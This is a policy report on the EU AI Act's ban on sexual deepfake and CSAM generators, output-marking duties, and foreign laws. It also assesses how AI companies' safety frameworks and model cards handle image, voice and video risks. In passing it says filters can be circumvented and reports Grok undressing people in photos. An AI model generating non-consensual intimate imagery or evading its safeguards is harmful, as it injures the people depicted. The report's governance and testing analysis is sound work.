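The AI Act's newest prohibition, a ban on nudification apps, applies regardless of size. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission hadn't proposed the ban. EU governments and the European Parliament both added it in 2026 while negotiating a bill to simplify the AI Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

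The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now adopted, bans systems that make or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The ban applies only if the person has not given explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

A company may not supply an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make sexualised deepfakes. It also may not supply a system built for other purposes if such deepfakes are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban therefore applies to general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated nudification apps (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes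 eindämmen will*).

A business that uses a system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such material. The AI Act doesn't regulate private individuals who use AI for personal purposes, so using AI at home to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph is a matter for criminal law.

The definition of intimate parts is narrow. It includes genitals and exposed buttocks or female breasts, and the law's introduction excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced would probably be legal under this ban, even though Grok was the main reason for it.

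In another respect, the ban is wider than its nickname suggests. It covers audio and counts a credible imitation of a person's voice as realistic, so it could apply to a voice-cloning tool that readily produces sexual recordings of a real person.

The ban on CSAM systems has an exception for people with a lawful reason to use them, and the law's introduction gives red teaming as an example. The exception depends on a defence in national law, so it doesn't solve the testing problem for companies in countries without one.

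### How much protection is enough

The law's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, limits on use, detection of abuse and a way to report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of making such material, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them. If people still get round them, the company must fix the weakness. A service meant for making intimate pictures has to get consent from the person shown and be able to demonstrate it.

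The obvious criticism is that "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" are vague. OpenAI measured a 0.52% unsafe rate for sexual prompts in the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, but that figure covers more than pictures of real people. The law sets no maximum rate, so even a figure for exactly the banned material would not show whether OpenAI complied. The wording is also inconsistent. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the introduction, which only helps to interpret the article, accepts a sufficient reduction. Köver notes that people can get round the blocks used by OpenAI and Google, so the difference could decide a real case.

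There are good reasons not to set a maximum failure rate. A company could meet it by choosing easy prompts, and a rate that is impressive in 2026 may be poor by 2028. A standard tied to the state of the art rises as filters improve. But companies need some idea of what regulators will accept, and the Commission could provide it by publishing a shared set of test prompts without setting a permanent pass mark. The word "demonstrably" also gives companies a strong reason to run tests and keep detailed records, because they will struggle to show compliance without them.

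AlgorithmWatch, quoted by Köver, warned that making developers liable for every misuse of an open model would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. The law partly addresses this concern, since how a developer released the system matters. According to Köver, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version.

That may not protect every developer. Switching off the filter in the original Stable Diffusion software, for example, was probably too easy to count as a "significant technical modification". A similar release today could break the ban if the filter were its only safeguard. Leaving sexual images out of the training data would be a better defence, because undoing that takes further training. Because the ban applies to AI systems, it is unclear how far it covers a developer who publishes only a model's weights and leaves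 others to build the software.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification app company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system, which would probably worry such a company more.

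National regulators are the main enforcers for many small apps, but the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems inside very large online platforms. The AI Office would therefore handle Grok on X, and almost certainly ChatGPT's image generator. News reports, including *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), have described national regulators as the main enforcers, which is not right for the largest companies. If a national regulator suspects that a system under the AI Office's responsibility breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

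The ban covers models of any size, but a model's size affects who enforces it. A start-up's national regulator is responsible if the start-up trains an image generator too small to count as a general-purpose model, or if it builds an app on another company's model.

Some national regulators aren't ready to enforce the rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper system for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament had yet to vote on the necessary law. Germany has given the job to its network regulator, which has more than 40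 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Many nudification apps are small and move easily between websites, so these gaps affect the services that national regulators are supposed to stop.

### The duty to mark outputs

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems are exempt if they only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Correcting the brightness of a photograph would presumably need no mark, but adding a person to it would.

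The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, therefore had four extra months, while Images 2.5, released in September, had to comply from its first day. Only providers got the extra time. 高 notes that organisations publishing deepfakes have had to disclose them since August.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small companies. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any provider that offers a system in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A Chinese company offering a video generator there, or an American company offering voice cloning, has the same duty as a European one.

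### American, British and Chinese rules on outputs

Other countries act at different points between the making of a tool and the spread of its outputs.

| Law | What triggers it | What it does | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Knowingly publishing an intimate image of a real person without consent, including a realistic fake, or threatening to | Up to two years in prison for publishing images of adults, three for children | 19 May 2025 |
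| US Take It Down Act, platform part | A valid request from the person shown | Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours and try to remove identical copies | 19 May 2026 |
| UK, sharing | Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent | Criminal offence | 31 January 2024 |
| UK, creation | Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to | Criminal offence | 6 February 2026 |
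| UK, nudification tools | Making or supplying a generator of such images | Up to three years in prison, with a defence for taking all reasonable steps | 29 June 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | Generating text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | Hidden labels in the file's metadata, and visible or audible ones where the public could be misled | 1 September 2025 |

The Take It Down Act doesn't cover an image that its maker never publishes or threatens to publish, and it places no duty on the company whose model made the image. It applies only to pictures and video, and a fake counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real image. Its main advantage is speed, because a platform must act even if the victim hasn't identified the person responsible. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform rules.

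British law covers making an intimate image, sharing it and supplying the tool that makes it. Its definition of an intimate image is wider than the EU's because it includes pictures in which only underwear covers the person's breasts, buttocks or genitals. Whether it includes swimwear is less clear. A company that sells one image generator in both Britain and the EU should therefore test it against the British definition.

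China's rules concentrate on telling people when content is AI-made. A synthetic voice, for example, needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound pattern. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers if a file is, or may be, AI-made. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months. Under an older rule, in force since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices must tell their users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

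### What each model has to comply with

The table applies these laws to typical models. "Frontier laws" means the EU's systemic-risk rules and the three American state laws.

| Model | EU general-purpose duties | Frontier laws | Laws on sexual images | Marking in the EU and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image or video generator | Usually | Only if very large or built on a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
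| Small downloadable image model | Often not | No | Yes, but unclear for weights alone | Yes for a complete system; less clear for weights alone |
| Voice feature that shares a frontier chat model | Yes | Yes | EU ban, for sexual audio | Yes |
| Small voice-cloning model | No | No | EU ban, for sexual audio | Yes |
| Protein or DNA model | Usually not | No | No | Probably not |
| Robot reasoning model that writes text | Usually | Only if very large or built on a frontier model | Unlikely to matter | For its text |
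| Robot action model | Usually not | No | No | No |

The largest gap in the frontier laws is their coverage of protein and DNA models. The laws exist partly because a model might help someone make a biological weapon, yet they apply to chat models that discuss biology and leave out ESM3 and Evo 2, which design sequences. Lowering the general compute threshold would be a poor fix because it would cover hundreds of harmless models from university groups with no legal staff. A rule based on training data would be more precise. For example, it could apply only to models trained on large amounts of data about viruses that infect humans.

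These laws also don't cover small voice-cloning models, except for the rules on marking AI-generated content and on sexual audio. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the caller uses, but only China's rule requires a company to check that a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. A duty to verify consent would suit this harm much better than a compute threshold, and some companies already verify it voluntarily.

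Current law only partly covers robot action models. Machinery law still applies to the robot, but the Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. At the current pace of releases, factories will probably be using several more generations of robot models before then.

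## Adapting company safety frameworks and safety reports

When the law doesn't require a test, companies follow their own rules on whether to run one. Large developers usually have a frontier safety framework for severe harms and a content policy for everyday ones such as sexual images and scams. Most of the harm from image, voice and video models falls under the content policy, but companies have written much more about how they judge severe risks.

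### Which models the frameworks cover

METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers "frontier AI models", which its glossary defines as models that can do a wide range of tasks and whose general abilities in reasoning and acting as agents are close to or better than those of Google's other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified when it was Google's strongest model. A music generator doesn't qualify, and a video generator or a robot action model probably doesn't either.

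Under section 1.3.2 of the framework, Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To identify such changes, Google considers the model's modality (the kinds of input and output it handles), size, origin and benchmark scores. Adding speech or image output could therefore lead to a new assessment, but doesn't do so automatically. For models that aren't at the frontier, Google says only that it may check whether they need an assessment.

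Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the framework's risk areas, in terms of a model's ability to manipulate users in direct interactions. That could apply to a persuasive voice model. It fits fake videos much less well, even though the risk area's name seems to cover them, because millions of people may watch a forged clip without ever using the model that made it.

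OpenAI's own policy, one of its two frameworks, is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks the three severe risks described earlier. According to The Decoder, the framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A fake sexual image of a real person is a plausible and measurable harm that is hard to reverse, but it affects far fewer people than the framework requires for a harm to count as severe. It also isn't new, since people faked photographs long before AI.

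Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories in the 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, while others were worried. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded important risk areas, including persuasion, which OpenAI had tested in GPT-4o's voice.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers only models that those laws define as frontier or systemic-risk models, so it would exclude most stand-alone image generators. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach. That is presumably why OpenAI tested Images 2.5 for biological and cyber risk.

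The governance framework includes harmful manipulation, with election interference as an example, but has no risk levels for it yet. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That is partly right, since whether a hundred fake videos amount to a campaign depends on who posts them and where. But a company can find out before release whether its model will make a convincing fake of a candidate, and the problem is much easier to fix then.

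The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 focused on some mix of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or does research on its own. None set a threshold for faked faces or cloned voices. This omission matters less for Anthropic, whose models mainly write text, than for xAI, which already had its framework when Grok began editing photographs to undress people. xAI could have launched that feature without crossing any threshold in its framework.

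### Who signs off

For severe risks, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders make the final decision. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the EU. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning.

Google's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. According to the Progress Report, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, and other groups review the applications built with them. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

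Reviewing models and applications separately makes sense, because the same video model may go into both a film-making tool and a chat app. But each group of reviewers may assume the other has dealt with a problem. For example, the model's reviewers may expect the app to block uploaded photographs of strangers, while the app's reviewers expect the model to refuse them.

Companies test their models extensively against content policies, but they don't publish a limit on how often a model may violate them. Google's content red team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, sound, images and video. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI doesn't state what rate of unsafe pictures would have stopped the launch, or who accepted the rate it measured. By contrast, it set its "High" threshold for biological risk in advance.

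### Two safety reports compared

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) show how much reports on image and video generators can differ.

| | Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Content tests | Adversarial prompts run against the whole system | Automated and human evaluations and red teaming, without details |
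| Number of prompts | Not given | Not given |
| Safety results | Rates for nine policy areas | None |
| Baseline | Images 2.0 on the same prompts | None |
| Statistical test | Yes, uncorrected for the number of comparisons | None |
| Harmless requests blocked | No separate figure | No figure, though failures in harmless use are a stated concern |
| Outside testers | None mentioned | None named; red teamers came from outside the development team |
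| Severe risks | Below "High" in biology and cyber, without scores | No section, but a link to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a chat model |
| Stated limitations | Possible labelling errors, uneven sample sizes, fixed prompts | Faults in the video, such as inconsistent edits and inaccurate text |
| Abilities held back | None mentioned | Changing what people say in a video |

OpenAI's card is much more useful than Google's. A reader can compare the new model with the old one, see which policy areas depend most on the filters, and work out roughly how small some of the samples were. Nobody outside Google can tell from its card whether the model failed one adversarial request in ten or one in ten thousand. Google did disclose an ability it had held back, so researchers know what to test if the company later releases it.

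Google also promised to publish evaluations when it offered the model to developers, but these covered how well the model makes and edits video, not its safety. Google DeepMind's index shows that it updated the Omni Flash card on 27 August, the day *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced a new version for developers. A card for version 1.2 followed on 5 November. The May card is still the right one for judging the original launch, because it was the one the public had when Google added the model to the Gemini app, YouTube, Flow and Flow Music.

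Google does publish safety scores for some chat models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from the previous model of −3.1% for text safety, −2.3% for answers about images and −10.4% for unjustified refusals. The minus signs presumably mean fewer failures. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether text failures fell from about 4% to 1% or from 40% to 37%. Even so, a similar comparison for video would have been much more useful than none.

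Some model cards refer readers to older ones. For Google's approach to evaluating content safety, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the 3.6 card, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers to the 3.5 card. For acceptable uses, the references continue from *Gemini 3.5 Flash* to the Gemini 3 Flash card, published in December 2025. This avoids repetition, and the approach may not have changed. But a reader who follows the links learns how Google tests, not whether it repeated the tests on the new model. A company could fix this by adding a line to each card with the date it last ran the tests.

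OpenAI's reports also vary in depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, on threat modelling and on use inside the company, as well as a change log. The Images 2.5 card covers all three severe risks in a few paragraphs. Much of this difference is reasonable, because a chat model that writes code could do far more damage than an image generator. It is harder to see why OpenAI documented one of its filters more fully than the image generator. OpenAI's (2026) card for its CSAM classifier has sections on performance across demographic groups and on testing by outside partners, both of which the Images 2.5 card lacks.

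Specialist media companies may disclose even less. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Midjourney got 14 points out of 100, the same as xAI, while the average was about 41 and IBM came first with 95. Midjourney was the only company scored that specialises in images and video, so its result is weak evidence about other specialist companies. The index also measures openness rather than safety, and a company could be very open about an unsafe model. But outsiders can check very little of what a company does if it scores only 14.

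### Annexes and thresholds

A company could keep one safety framework and add a short annex for each type of model. This is our own suggestion, based on the gaps above. The voice annex might limit how many seconds of prohibited speech a user may hear, and the robot annex might set limits on force and distance. Each annex would list the required tests, the highest acceptable failure rate and the person who can approve an exception. The main advantage is that a team launching a voice model would find its tests in the same framework other teams use, instead of adapting rules written for chat.

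The best objection to writing annexes for each type of model is that one model can produce several types of output. Images 2.6 also makes animations, so it is no longer purely an image model. Annexes would therefore work better if they applied to each type of output. The image annex would cover the model's still pictures, and its animations would also have to pass the relevant video tests.

Companies could also define thresholds by harm, regardless of the type of output. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about image tests, though not about company frameworks, when they say testers should ask what a picture lets someone do. A threshold might be that a stranger can get a convincing fake of a private person within ten attempts, whether the fake is a photograph, a voice message or a video. OpenAI's biological category already works this way to some extent, since it applied the same "High"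 threshold to diagrams as to text.

However, harm depends on things a company can't measure before release, such as who receives the fake and whether they believe it. A threshold based on ability wouldn't distinguish between most good image generators, because they can already draw a convincing face. For everyday abuse, the threshold should be based on how often the safeguards fail.

Companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. In OpenAI's governance framework, the middle level of biological risk depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is sensible when the same dangerous ability is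 already freely available, but applying it to fake images would let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's avoids this problem but becomes less realistic every year.

### Whole systems and outside testers

OpenAI has partly moved towards testing the whole system instead of the model alone, as it did for Images 2.5. The argument for this is that people use the whole system, so its failure rate is the one that affects them.

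But a good result for the system can hide a weak model, as with the sexual prompts in that test, where most of the protection came from the filters. System results also go out of date quickly, because a company may adjust a filter several times between releases. OpenAI limits its findings to the model and safeguard settings it tested. Companies should publish results for both the system and the model alone when they lawfully can. If they plan to release the weights, the result for the model alone matters far more.

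Several groups want independent testers to have lawful access to systems with safeguards removed. Stanford researchers have proposed the legal safe harbor described earlier, and François and colleagues want outside bodies to test CSAM classifiers on closed servers. This kind of access already works in biology, where SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, according to its Progress Report. But OpenAI's and Google's frameworks make outside help optional, so either company could skip it for an image or voice model.

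The most serious objection to giving testers an unfiltered model is that criminals would want to use it, and each additional tester adds an account that someone could steal. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the company's servers, with every request logged. Testers who depend on the company for access and payment may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings, so their contracts should guarantee the right to publish after a short delay, with dangerous details removed.

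### A fresh review for new features

OpenAI already accepts that a model can become riskier without anyone retraining it. For models under the EU rules, it promises to update the model's safety report after a serious incident, or if new uses or connections to OpenAI's other systems materially increase the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

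These promises cover severe risk. Another of this report's own suggestions is to extend them to ordinary content, and the Grok case is the best argument for doing so. If xAI had reviewed image editing together with Grok's public replies, the danger would have been obvious.

A feature would need a review only if it adds a new kind of input or output, a tool, an audience or a way of publishing. This short list of triggers would deal with most of the usual objection, which is that products change every week and that staff who have to review everything soon stop reading carefully. For Images 2.6, the animations would need a review, but the 50% increase in speed wouldn't.

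### The burden on small developers

More tests cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily. This objection is more serious for some tests than for others. Even a small company that can afford to offer an image generator to the public can afford to run 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts through it, leaving out the sexual tests that need special precautions. At five cents each, the pictures cost $150, and a person who spends ten seconds on each one can grade them all in a little over eight hours.

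A start-up can't easily run tests that require a bioweapons specialist, dozens of speakers or lawyers in several countries. The company that supplied the base model should share its test results and prompts, and a public body could maintain common test sets. Expensive tests should be required only where the model could plausibly cause the harm being tested for, so a generator of company logos wouldn't need a biology review.

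Exempting small developers entirely would be a mistake, because a company's size is a poor predictor of the damage it can do. Many nudification apps come from very small businesses.

### Keeping severe risks in focus

Another objection is that frameworks for severe harms would lose focus if they also covered everyday abuse. Senior staff have limited time, and a committee that also has to decide rules on swimwear may give too little attention to tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Google's framework already focuses on severe harms and leaves other risks to the company's wider safety practices.

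This objection is largely right, and the two kinds of risk need different measurements. Even one successful biological weapon could be catastrophic, so it makes sense to ask whether the model has the ability to help at all. With fake images, some failures are certain when a model makes billions of pictures a week, so the company has to decide how many it will tolerate and how quickly it will respond. Using the same scale for both would overstate the danger of image generators or understate the danger of catastrophic risks.

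Companies would therefore do better to attach the annexes for images, voice and video to the content policy and leave the severe-harm thresholds in a separate document. Like the better frontier frameworks, the content policy would still need limits written before the test, a named person who can accept the remaining risk, and a published record of the decision. Biological design models are the main exception, because their most important risk belongs in the severe-harm framework.

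### A checklist for judging a report

The table gives six questions to ask about any safety report on a non-chat model. A missing answer doesn't show that the model is unsafe, but a business can ask the developer for it before buying access.

| Question | A useful answer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company test? | The exact version, mode and product, and each kind of input and output | Results that belong to the chat model underneath |
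| On how many cases? | The number of different prompts in each policy area, and of attempts per prompt | A failure rate of zero from a few dozen prompts |
| Against which baseline? | The previous version, on the same prompts and with the same grader | An improvement with no starting rate |
| With which safeguards on? | Separate results for the model alone and for the whole system | Results from the app presented as if they covered the API |
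| Who did the testing? | The names of outside testers, their access, who paid them and what they found | "External red teaming" with no findings |
| What did the company leave out? | A list of untested harms, languages and features, with reasons | No figure for harmless requests that the filters blocked |

The last question takes the most work to answer, because companies rarely list what they didn't test. A good start is to compare the report with one for an earlier model, as with OpenAI's two voice cards, and note every test missing from the newer one.
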